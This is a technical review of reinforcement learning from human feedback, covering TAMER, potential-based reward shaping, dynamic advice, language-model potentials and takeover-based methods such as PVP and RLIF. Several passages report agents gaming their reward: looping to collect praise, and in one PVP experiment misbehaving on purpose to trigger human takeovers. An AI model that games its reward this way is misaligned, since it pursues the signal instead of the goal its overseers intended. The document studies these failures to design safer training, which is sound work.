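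Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each discount factor and kept between 20 and 23 per group. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1, where the sum of feedback has no limit and is a poor guide to action. No two groups differed significantly, although the gap between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). For γ up to 0.9, agents that received more praise relative to blame now did better. The correlation was also positive at 0.99 and 1, but not significantly so.

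This was the first time that people had successfully trained an agent that looked many long steps ahead. However, γ = 0.99 had no clear advantage over γ = 0 on success rates alone. Comparisons with the earlier experiment are also less reliable because the two used different groups of trainers. At γ = 0, whether the task ends does not affect how the agent learns, so any difference between the experiments in that condition must come from the trainers or from chance.

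### Learning the goal as well as the steps

The stronger argument for a high γ is that the agent may learn where the goal is, but this depends on what the trainer praises. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one teaches only which steps are correct, whatever γ is. The agent can learn the goal itself from a trainer who praises it only for getting there. Real trainers may do either or a mix of both, so Knox and Stone ran two tests on the agents that had reached the goal five times.

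In the first test, they started each agent from each of ten cells that were not on the shortest route and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal. Agents trained with a higher γ succeeded more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten cells. However, some of these agents may have visited the cells during training, and the amount of practice may have varied with γ.

The second test blocked the shortest route two cells before the goal. The program set H to 0 for the two actions that used to lead into the blocked cell, because the trainer had never judged their new effects. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

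An agent with γ = 0 has learned only which steps were approved, and those steps no longer lead to the goal. At a high γ, praise received near the goal also raises the value of cells on other routes, so the agent can plan around the obstacle. Even so, more than half of the agents at γ = 0.99 failed this test. They had learned something about the goal, but often not enough to find another route.

### When updates stay close to the agent

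VI-TAMER can update all 30 cells many times between steps. Updating every state this often is impossible in a large task, and most methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), mainly update states near those the agent visits. To study the effect of updating only nearby states, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current position and updates only the actions on those paths. A search rule chooses the paths, favouring actions that look valuable or that the search has seldom tried.

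In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, 22 trainers used VI-TAMER and 19 used aVI-TAMER. The median agent first reached the goal after 70 steps with VI-TAMER and after 250 with aVI-TAMER. Far fewer aVI-TAMER agents reached the goal ten times within the 450 steps allowed (p = 0.0001).

aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per step against 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result, because the number of possible paths grows so quickly that four times as many updates would have extended the full search by less than one step. They suspect the positivity bias instead. All values start at 0, and mostly positive feedback raises the values of the cells that the program updates. Familiar cells then look better than cells it has never updated, so the agent stays near them and the program updates them again. The trainer cannot correct this by praising the cells near the goal,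 because the agent never goes there.

Starting all values high would make unfamiliar cells look attractive, but the agent would then explore much of the maze against the trainer's wishes and seem to ignore the trainer. H also changes throughout training. If the program resets the values to a high level after each change, it discards what it has learned, and the effect of setting them high only once soon wears off. In 2013 Knox and Stone ruled out this remedy for complex tasks. In their later article they suggested starting H at an estimate of the average feedback, a milder remedy that they had not tested.

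Making the task continuing did not clearly improve aVI-TAMER's overall performance, but agents may have been less likely to relapse. Of the agents that completed the shortest route at least once, 4 of 11 went back to worse behaviour in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one (p = 0.09).

Results were more favourable in mountain car, where Knox and Stone reran the 19 frozen models with a car that went back to the start after reaching the top. Performance improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 the car took an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt. But performance still got worse as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. The best result, at γ = 0.7, was only 8.4 steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

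A final experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the attempt, so a trainer who only punished would teach the agent to jump in. At γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER again did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times). In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER was more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone attribute this to aVI-TAMER's weaker planner being less likely to find the loops that would have kept it from the goal.

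Knox and Stone recommended a low γ for practical systems, because local updates are hard to avoid in large tasks. For research, they recommended continuing tasks with a high γ. The open problem there was to find a method that could look far ahead without updating every state.

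## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In the A-B-G example, praise causes a loop because the robot keeps its 0.5 for stepping from A to B even after it steps back. A designer can prevent this by taking the praise back whenever the robot undoes its progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general rule for doing so. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and for each step from s to s' adds to the task reward

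F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The method is called potential-based shaping.

### Why a loop cannot pay

Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Later terms cancel in the same way, and after T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. On an endless path, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of 0. The total is then −Φ(s₀) on every path. All action values in a state s therefore fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order does not change. *Partial Identifiability and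 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, not only which one is best.

In the example, let Φ(B) be 0.5 and the other two potentials 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.45 for the step from A to B and −0.5 for either step out of B. Going on from B is now worth 0.5 and stepping back 0.31. Both values are 0.5 lower than under the task reward alone, so going on is still better by 0.19. A robot that loops forever from B receives a discounted total of −0.5 + 0.405 − 0.405 + … = −0.5.

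A circuit of n steps adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is a loss only if Φ(s) is positive. With Φ(B) = −0.5, each circuit gains 0.095, and looping forever gains 0.5 in total. The robot still finishes, because finishing gains the same 0.5 immediately and also brings the task reward.

If G broke the rule about final states by having a potential of −2, finishing would add 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and no later step would cancel it. The robot would then choose the loop. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when a program cuts an attempt off after a fixed number of steps.

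### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then in some task with the same states and actions, no policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it. The added reward may still be harmless in many other tasks.

For example, no choice of potentials produces praise of 0.2 for each forward step and 0 for a step back. As calculated earlier, this praise does not stop the robot from finishing when the goal reward is 1. If the goal reward were 0.7, finishing from B would be worth 0.9 and looping about 0.95, so the same praise would make the robot loop instead of finishing. A designer who does not know the task reward cannot rule this out.

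A designer who knows more about the task has other safe options. One who knows the probability of each outcome of an action can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Knowing only which transitions are possible may not help. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that, for certain patterns of possible transitions, the potential form is still the only addition that is always safe.

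The guarantee also requires a task reward. Bahrpeyma restricts it to rewards added to one, which excludes systems that replace the task reward with a model of human preferences. If a person's feedback is the only source of reward and enters as a potential, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A person can therefore use potentials to help an agent find a goal that the task reward already specifies, but not to teach it a new one.

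### Shaping and starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a program can get the same effect without adding any reward. The proof compares two Q-learning programs that store their values in tables and have the same learning rate and experience. The shaped program starts its table at Q₀(s,a) and receives F on top of the task reward. The unshaped program starts at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward.

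Let Δ(s,a) be the total change to an entry since the start. Before the first step, Δ is 0 everywhere in both tables. Suppose the two programs still have the same Δ for every entry after some number of steps. On the next step, the shaped program's error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s',a') + Δ(s',a')] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the unshaped program's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s',a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s',a')] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

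Φ(s') does not depend on the action a', so we can take it out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both programs then change the same entry by the same amount, so Δ remains the same in both tables. By induction, this holds after every step.

The robot's first trip shows this with α = 1, Q₀ = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5. For the step from A to B, the shaped target is 0.45 + 0, and the unshaped target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5, also 0.45. When the robot takes the final step, the shaped program raises its entry for that step from 0 to 0.5, and the unshaped program raises its entry from 0.5 to 1.

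The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so the programs behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between values. Rules that meet this condition include always taking the best action, doing so with occasional random actions, and softmax, which makes probabilities proportional to e raised to each value. The programs can behave differently if they choose actions with probability proportional to the values themselves. The robot would then go on from B 55 per cent of the time with values of 1 and 0.81, but 62 per cent of the time with the shaped values of 0.5 and 0.31.

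Potential-based shaping and value initialisation are therefore equivalent when values are stored in a table. Experience gradually overwrites the starting values, so the effect of shaping is also temporary. Wiewiora extended the result to Sarsa and to methods that pass errors back to earlier actions, and recommended that designers using a table set its starting values instead of shaping the reward.

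A neural network is harder to start at a chosen function, and each update also changes its values for other states. The shaping reward may be easier to use in this case, since Φ can draw on any information about the state, including details the network does not receive. A program can recover the equivalence by storing a fixed Φ outside the network and adding it to each value it reads from the network. If Φ changes during training, the best policy still stays the same as long as each step subtracts the same potential the previous step added. However, as Müller and Kudenko note, starting values alone can no longer reproduce the effect.

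### How a harmless potential can slow learning

The equivalence also means that a poor potential slows learning as much as poor starting values do. Wiewiora warned that if an agent's values start below the true ones, the number of steps it needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the values start high and the task has no randomness, that number grows only polynomially.

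Suppose every state except the goal has a potential of −1, γ is 0.9 and the table of action values starts at 0. Each ordinary step then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. The value of the first action the agent tries in a state rises above those of the untried actions, so the agent repeats it, even if it leads into a wall. With a potential of +1, each ordinary step earns −0.1, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried.

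Müller and Kudenko turned this into a condition for the first update. If all values start at Q_init, an action's value rises after its first trial only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

Ideally, this would hold for every step to a higher potential and for no others. A potential can fail to achieve this even when Φ(s) is the true value of each state. The best actions then earn a total of 0, and all others earn less. On a 25-by-25 grid with this potential, an agent whose values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

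Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot solve the problem in general, because final states limit how large the potential can be. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and values start at 0, the potentials have to stay between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 would make the reward for stepping into the goal negative. Müller and Kudenko instead add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which raises the reward for each ordinary step by b. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q_init − r cancels the mismatch between the starting values, Q_init, and the ordinary step reward, r.

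In their grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, the agents reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b had this value. Results were less reliable when each step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, the right b is then 1, which lowers the potentials by 20. Any step that ends an attempt therefore gains 20, even if the attempt ends only because it has reached the program's limit of 250 steps. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a cell where an earlier attempt had been cut off.

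The formula was also useful for choosing b for agents with neural networks. In mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1, agents succeeded reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 did best. In cart pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each step gives a reward of 1, so the formula suggests a negative b. Values of b at or below 0 sped up learning, and positive values led to almost complete failure.

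Even a sensible potential may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale than the ordinary ones, which could save a designer some tuning.

### Advice about actions

A state potential says nothing about which action to take, whereas people usually judge actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 by giving each pair of state and action its own potential. In their look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

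F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, leaving −Φ(s,a). This amount now differs between actions in the same state, so Q alone no longer ranks them correctly. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

Q augmentation, the Knox and Stone method that uses Q + βH in place of Q everywhere, turns out to be the same thing. Moving the two H terms in its Sarsa error next to the reward gives

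r + [γβH(s',a') − βH(s,a)] + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)

The bracketed term is the look-ahead reward with Φ = βH, and the rest is the ordinary Sarsa error. Q augmentation also chooses actions by Q + βH, as look-ahead advice requires. Knox and Stone state the equivalence for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and for policies that do not change when a constant is added to all the action values in a state.

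The connection to starting values follows from defining Z(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βH(s,a). In terms of Z, the error is r + γZ(s',a') − Z(s,a), which is the ordinary error for the task reward. If β and H are fixed and Q is stored in a table, any change to Q changes Z by the same amount. The program therefore behaves exactly like unshaped Sarsa with a table that starts at Q₀ + βH, so a person's praise only raises the starting values of the favoured actions.

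This argument fails if the designer reduces β during training, because Z then changes without any new experience. In the example, Z settles at the true task values, so with β = 1 the stored Q values are 0.5 for going on from B and 0.81 for stepping back. If the designer then sets β to 0, the robot steps back from B until it relearns the values, even though the advice was correct. In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone reduced β over time for their other three methods but kept it fixed for Q augmentation.

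### Turning praise into a potential

Someone who wants to encourage an action might give it a potential Φ of 1 and leave all other potentials at 0. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, point out that the shaping reward for taking the action is then 0 − 1 = −1. If the agent adds Φ back to Q when it chooses, this penalty only cancels the action's initial advantage of 1. If it chooses by Q alone, it learns to avoid the action the person wanted.

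To give an actual reward of 1 for the action, the person would have to set the potentials of whatever comes next, which requires knowing where each action leads. Suppose the robot always goes on to G, and we want F to equal the usual praise of 0.5 for each forward step and 0 for a step back. The potentials have to be

- −0.5 for going on from B
- −(0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = −0.95 for the step from A
- 0.9 × (−0.95) = −0.855 for stepping back from B

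Each of these is the negative of the total discounted praise the robot would collect from that point on. So the required potential is the value function for the negated praise, and an agent can learn that function from experience.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built their method, dynamic potential-based advice, on this idea. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It chooses the next action from Q alone, with occasional random actions.
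2. It updates Φ by Sarsa, using the negated advice as the reward.
3. It adds γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) to the task reward, taking the first potential from after the update and the second from before it.
4. It updates Q with this combined reward.

They proved that, for a fixed policy, the average shaping reward equals the original advice once Φ has converged. They also argued that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged as long as Φ started at 0.

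The first test was a simple version of the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice gave 1 for every move right or down. In 50 runs of 100 attempts each, an agent that received the advice directly as reward got worse over time as it discovered a loop. An agent with dynamic advice learned considerably faster than one without advice.

In cart pole, the advice gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An attempt ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The results below are the average number of steps in the last ten of 100 attempts, first with each method's best discount factor and then with the same one for all methods.

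| Method | Best γ for each | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as a potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Dynamic advice did best in both comparisons. But cart pole is a poor test of whether advice changes the best policy, because a loop that keeps the pole up forever counts as success. That is probably why adding the advice to the reward also did well.

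### The flaw in dynamic advice

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the invariance claim was wrong. The 2015 proof added up the shaping rewards from the start of training, which leaves −Φ₀(s,a), the negative of the initial potential. But an agent that visits a state at time t collects shaping rewards only from then on, and these add up to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the potential at that time. Starting Φ at 0 therefore removes the leftover term only for the first action of training. For every later action, the agent would have to add the current Φₜ(s,a) to Q.

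In the example, Φ has settled at −0.5 for going on from B and −0.855 for stepping back. The values in Q are then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 0.81 + 0.855 = 1.665, so the robot steps back. Adding the praise to the reward gave the same numbers, because the method was designed to make the average shaping reward equal to the praise. Before Φ settles, the shaping reward differs from the praise, so an agent can still learn differently from one that receives the praise directly, as happened on the grid.

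Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice of 1 for each move away from it, so a single bad move earned as much as reaching the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to converge to the best policy, even when they explored more. Agents that added Φₜ when choosing actions found the best policy.

When the advice was reversed to favour moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. For example, suppose the robot finishes from B for the first time, with both learning rates at 0.5 and all estimates at 0. The shaping reward is 0 because Φ has not yet changed for this action, so Q rises to 0.5. The praise of 0.5 moves Φ to −0.25. The corrected score is therefore 0.25, half of what it would be without praise. Later shaping rewards make up the difference, but they always reflect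 an older and less negative Φ than the one the agent adds to Q when it chooses an action.

Behboudian and colleagues concluded that neither version met all three of their requirements: accept any advice, preserve the best policy, and learn faster when the advice is good. They proposed using the advice to influence the choice of action instead of the reward, and gradually removing that influence. Others have continued to look for a safe conversion. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) derives a condition under which potentials can depend on more than the current state and action, and uses it to convert almost any added reward into a form that preserves the best policies.

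### Potentials from language models

Language models can now supply advice that once had to come from a person, but much of it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models wrote reward functions that did not have to take the potential form. The paper warns that bonuses given at every step can favor longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus can change which path is best.

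Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested whether potential-based shaping makes unreliable advice usable. They gave a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot's attempts and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a second model on these answers to score each state. They mapped the scores to a range of 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and used them as the potential. Whenever the scores changed, they recomputed the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

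The experiments covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each method. The potential improved on the task reward alone in all seven, though only slightly in two. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko also added a learned preference score directly to the task reward, following an earlier method. This helped about as much as the potential in the tasks of opening a window and opening a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

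The image labels were often wrong. In the two tasks with the smallest gains, opening a drawer and opening a door, they were right about 48 per cent of the time, no better than always picking the same image. Using the score as a potential still did not reduce returns below those from the task reward alone, whereas using it as a reward did. In another test, with 20 runs per setting, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate. The agent learned faster once at least 60 per cent of the labels were correct. Labels that were always wrong slowed it at first, but it still learned to open the door.

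These results fit the theory well, since bad advice mostly slowed learning rather than changing what the agent finally learned. The size of the benefit is less certain because the main comparison had only five runs. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy in the time available.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a potential that depends on a subgoal as well as the state. A language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one. They present a proof that even badly wrong scores cannot change the best policy, but make no claim about learning speed. On a task with three states, they checked four potentials, including one up to 20 times as large as the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

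However, their algorithm breaks the cancellation whenever the subgoal changes. It adds γΦ for the new state under the old subgoal, then on the next step subtracts Φ for that state under the new subgoal. If Φ is 1 under the finished subgoal and 0 under the next, the agent keeps a bonus of γ that is never subtracted. The proof would apply if the algorithm used the new subgoal in both terms.

The numerical check has a similar gap, because the final state kept its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported value of the starting state is 0.71 (0.9 − 1 + 0.81). With a final potential of 0, it would have been −0.1. In the same task, if the potential were −3 everywhere, staying at the start forever would be worth 2, more than the 1.47 for finishing. The published method uses scores of 0 or more, so it would not produce this failure, but the check does not establish that every potential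 is safe.

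## Feedback used directly as an action value

Potential-based shaping helps only if a task reward already defines the goal. TAMER picks the action that the feedback model H rates highest and needs no task reward, so the trainer alone decides what the agent learns. Later methods use a person's judgement to train a value network that also learns by bootstrapping, so one correction can affect states the person never judged.

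### TAMER step by step

In the mountain-car version of TAMER, the car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each one. The program works as follows:

1. The trainer presses a key, which the program turns into a number h, such as +1.
2. The program divides credit for the press among recent steps, assuming a uniform distribution of reaction delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.
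3. The program subtracts the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for these steps from h. If H is still 0 everywhere and h is 1, the error is 1.
4. It adjusts the weights of a linear model to reduce the error, and steps with more credit have more influence on the adjustment.
5. In the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest H(s,a).

Knox and Stone justify this by comparing it with learning from delayed reward, where any earlier action might be responsible for the result. An attentive trainer has already weighed the consequences, so the program only has to divide credit among the few steps before the press. As in the A-B-G example, H only has to rank the actions in each state correctly.

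The agent can also explore without random actions. When the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another action, so the agent tries that one. This works only if the trainer knows about the better action. The argument for using feedback as an action value also depends on the trainer seeing what an action will lead to. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for later work.

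### Fast learning and a lower ceiling

Nine people each trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris after two practice runs. Knox and Stone compared the agents with published results for methods that learn from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
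| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest at the start, but the best methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The experiment does not show how much the agent was limited by their teaching and how much by the linear model.

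The difference was smaller in mountain car. With 19 trainers, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five attempts and about as well after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than Sarsa(λ).

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, attribute the pattern to the quality of the two signals. Task reward carries little information at each step but defines the best behaviour exactly. Human feedback carries much more information, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. An agent that learns only from feedback cannot correct these errors.

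### Deep TAMER

A linear model is of little use when the state is an image. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested this on the Atari game Bowling. Each state consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, the researchers trained part of the network to compress such images to 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them, so only a small network on top had to be trained from the human's feedback.

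Deep TAMER also changed how the program fits H. TAMER fits only the credit-weighted sum of predictions to the press. With the credits in the mountain-car example, predictions of 4, 0 and 0 would fit a press of +1, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with h separately and weights the squared error by the credit, so it pulls all three predictions towards 1. It also stores every press and learns from it repeatedly. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, while the program ran an update from stored feedback every 10 steps.

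Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Neither standard deep reinforcement learning nor the original TAMER learned anything useful in 15 minutes. The comparison with TAMER does not show which change mattered most, because the network, the loss and the reuse of feedback all changed at once. The experiment also covered only one game.

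Bowling shows that TAMER's performance is limited by how well the trainer can judge play, and trainers may judge better than they play. Seeing that a throw knocked down few pins is much easier than timing the throw.

### Writing corrections into a value network

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use takeovers instead of approval. A person watches the agent and holds down a button to take control. During the takeover, the program records both the person's action, a_h, and the action the agent would have taken, a_n. It trains a value network Q towards +1 for a_h and −1 for a_n by minimising

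[Q(s,a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s,a_n) + 1]²

The method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), adds another loss for every recorded step, whoever was in control:

[Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s',a')]²

This is the Q-learning error with the reward removed. The agent would learn nothing from minimizing it alone, because a value of 0 everywhere makes the error zero. The labels fix the values where the person took over, and bootstrapping from them sets the values elsewhere.

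Suppose the robot in the A-B-G example is about to step back from B, and the person takes over and moves it on to G. Stepping back gets −1 and going on gets +1. The bootstrapped loss pulls the value of going on towards 0, because the attempt ends at G. If both losses have equal weight, the value settles at 0.5. The step from A to B then has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though the person never judged it. TAMER could only estimate a number for that step from its similarity to steps the trainer had judged, regardless of where the step led.

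Unlike rewards, the labels do not accumulate. If the robot goes from B to A and back, it reaches the same 0.5 two steps later. Without its −1 label, stepping back would therefore be worth 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41, which is still less than going on. Over a long takeover with γ = 0.99, each value settles near 0.99, whereas a reward of +1 at every step would add up to about 100.

Peng and colleagues also considered using the same numbers as rewards. The agent never carries out the rejected action, so the next state is unknown and the program cannot compute a target for that action. This leaves only the +1 for the person's actions. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave all the time because misbehaving made the person take control.

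PVP limits this incentive but does not remove it. In a table of values, a step towards the site of an earlier takeover has a positive target, while a step along an unlabelled route to the goal has a target of 0, because reaching the goal earns no reward. Another takeover can correct the agent, but this makes more work for the person. The training procedure probably helped, since the researchers advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which placed labels along whole routes.

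The values of different actions in an unjudged state can also be hard to tell apart. At γ = 0.99, if two actions reach the same labelled state one step apart, their values differ by only about 1 per cent, and a network's errors can easily hide that difference.

### Driving with PVP

The main test used MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car must reach its destination through traffic and obstacles. People trained the agents in 50 scenes, and the researchers tested them without human help in 50 others. Two of the comparison methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, imitate the person's corrections. HACO learns values from takeovers but does not bound those values. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods that received the task reward.

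| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| PVP without bootstrapping | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| TD3 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |

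The fall from 86 to 22 per cent when bootstrapping was removed is the best evidence that carrying the labels to other states matters. PVP also needed the least human control of the full methods. However, Peng and colleagues had only five participants, reported each experiment's best checkpoint and gave no measure of spread for the other human-supervised methods.

All the methods with a human supervisor had far fewer training crashes than trial and error, and both imitation methods had fewer than PVP, so the safety in training came mainly from the person. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues prove that the discounted number of unwanted actions in training is at most (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ), where κ is the rate at which the person misses bad actions, ε is the person's own error rate and ψ is the share of steps in which the person takes over. The bound does not cover the finished agent, which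 averaged 0.90 crashes per test episode, compared with 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for a human driver.

PVP also worked in other simulations. In CARLA, another driving simulator, it succeeded in 73 per cent of tests after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control. TD3 never succeeded, even after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one person used PVP to train a driving agent in 16 minutes. In a grid world where DQN failed, PVP learned to cross two rooms and open the door between them.

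Two choices made a large difference in CARLA. The program draws half of each training batch from takeovers, so that rare corrections do not get lost among the agent's own steps. Success fell to 33 per cent without this sampling. Success fell to 20 per cent when the agent chose its actions partly at random, because the car oscillated and the person could not respond in time.

The designer chooses the size of the labels, but this matters little in PVP without a task reward. Doubling both labels doubles all the values that minimise the losses and leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The size does matter when the program also uses a task reward. When Peng and colleagues added one, success fell from 86 to 76 per cent in MetaDrive and from 73 to 47 per cent in CARLA. They suggest that the reward did not match what people wanted. Conflicting scales may also have contributed, because the reward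 is based on metres of progress plus 10 for arriving, while the labels pull values towards 1 and −1.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, tested a version called PVP4Real on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. It adds an imitation term that makes the policy more likely to repeat the person's actions. Each robot learned from scratch within 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the delivery robot avoided people who were moving in 90 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 45 per cent for behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrations. The four-legged robot followed a person in every trial, including around sharp turns not seen in training, where behavioural cloning always failed.

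Both methods used the same amount of human data, about 2,000 steps, but only PVP4Real received corrections to its own mistakes. As Zhang and colleagues explain, an agent that copies demonstrations can drift into states they do not cover, where its errors compound. The robot experiments therefore show the benefit of live correction more clearly than the benefit of value labels.

### The same takeovers as a penalty

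The failed experiment with rewards of +1 does not rule out other ways of using takeovers as reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives −1 for the agent's last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then sums these penalties over future steps. The person's actions go into the data but get no bonus.

Suppose a car drifts towards an obstacle, and a safety driver takes over and brakes hard. PVP labels hard braking +1. Once the network has learned this, the drift just before the takeover has a target of 0.99, because it led to a state where a good action was available. RLIF gives the drift −1, and bootstrapping can pass the penalty back to the earlier steps that made it unavoidable. Luo and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake hard in them.

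PVP assumes that the person's actions are worth copying, and Peng and colleagues warn that poor demonstrations damage learning. RLIF depends instead on when the person takes over. It models a takeover as likely when the agent's action is worse than the person's own by more than a margin δ. The person judges this with a reference value function, and their judgement may be better than their own driving.

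Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the policy the person acts by, and V_ref the value of the policy the person judges by. ε measures how often the learned policy differs from these two. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only V_exp. The agent can therefore outperform its trainer if the trainer judges well enough. However, a lower upper bound does not prove that RLIF will do better on a given task.

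The simulated tests used programs in place of people. The scores below are for the least skilled "experts", on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score.

| Task (expert's skill) | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen (10) | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker (20) | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper (15) | 108 | 75 | 25 |

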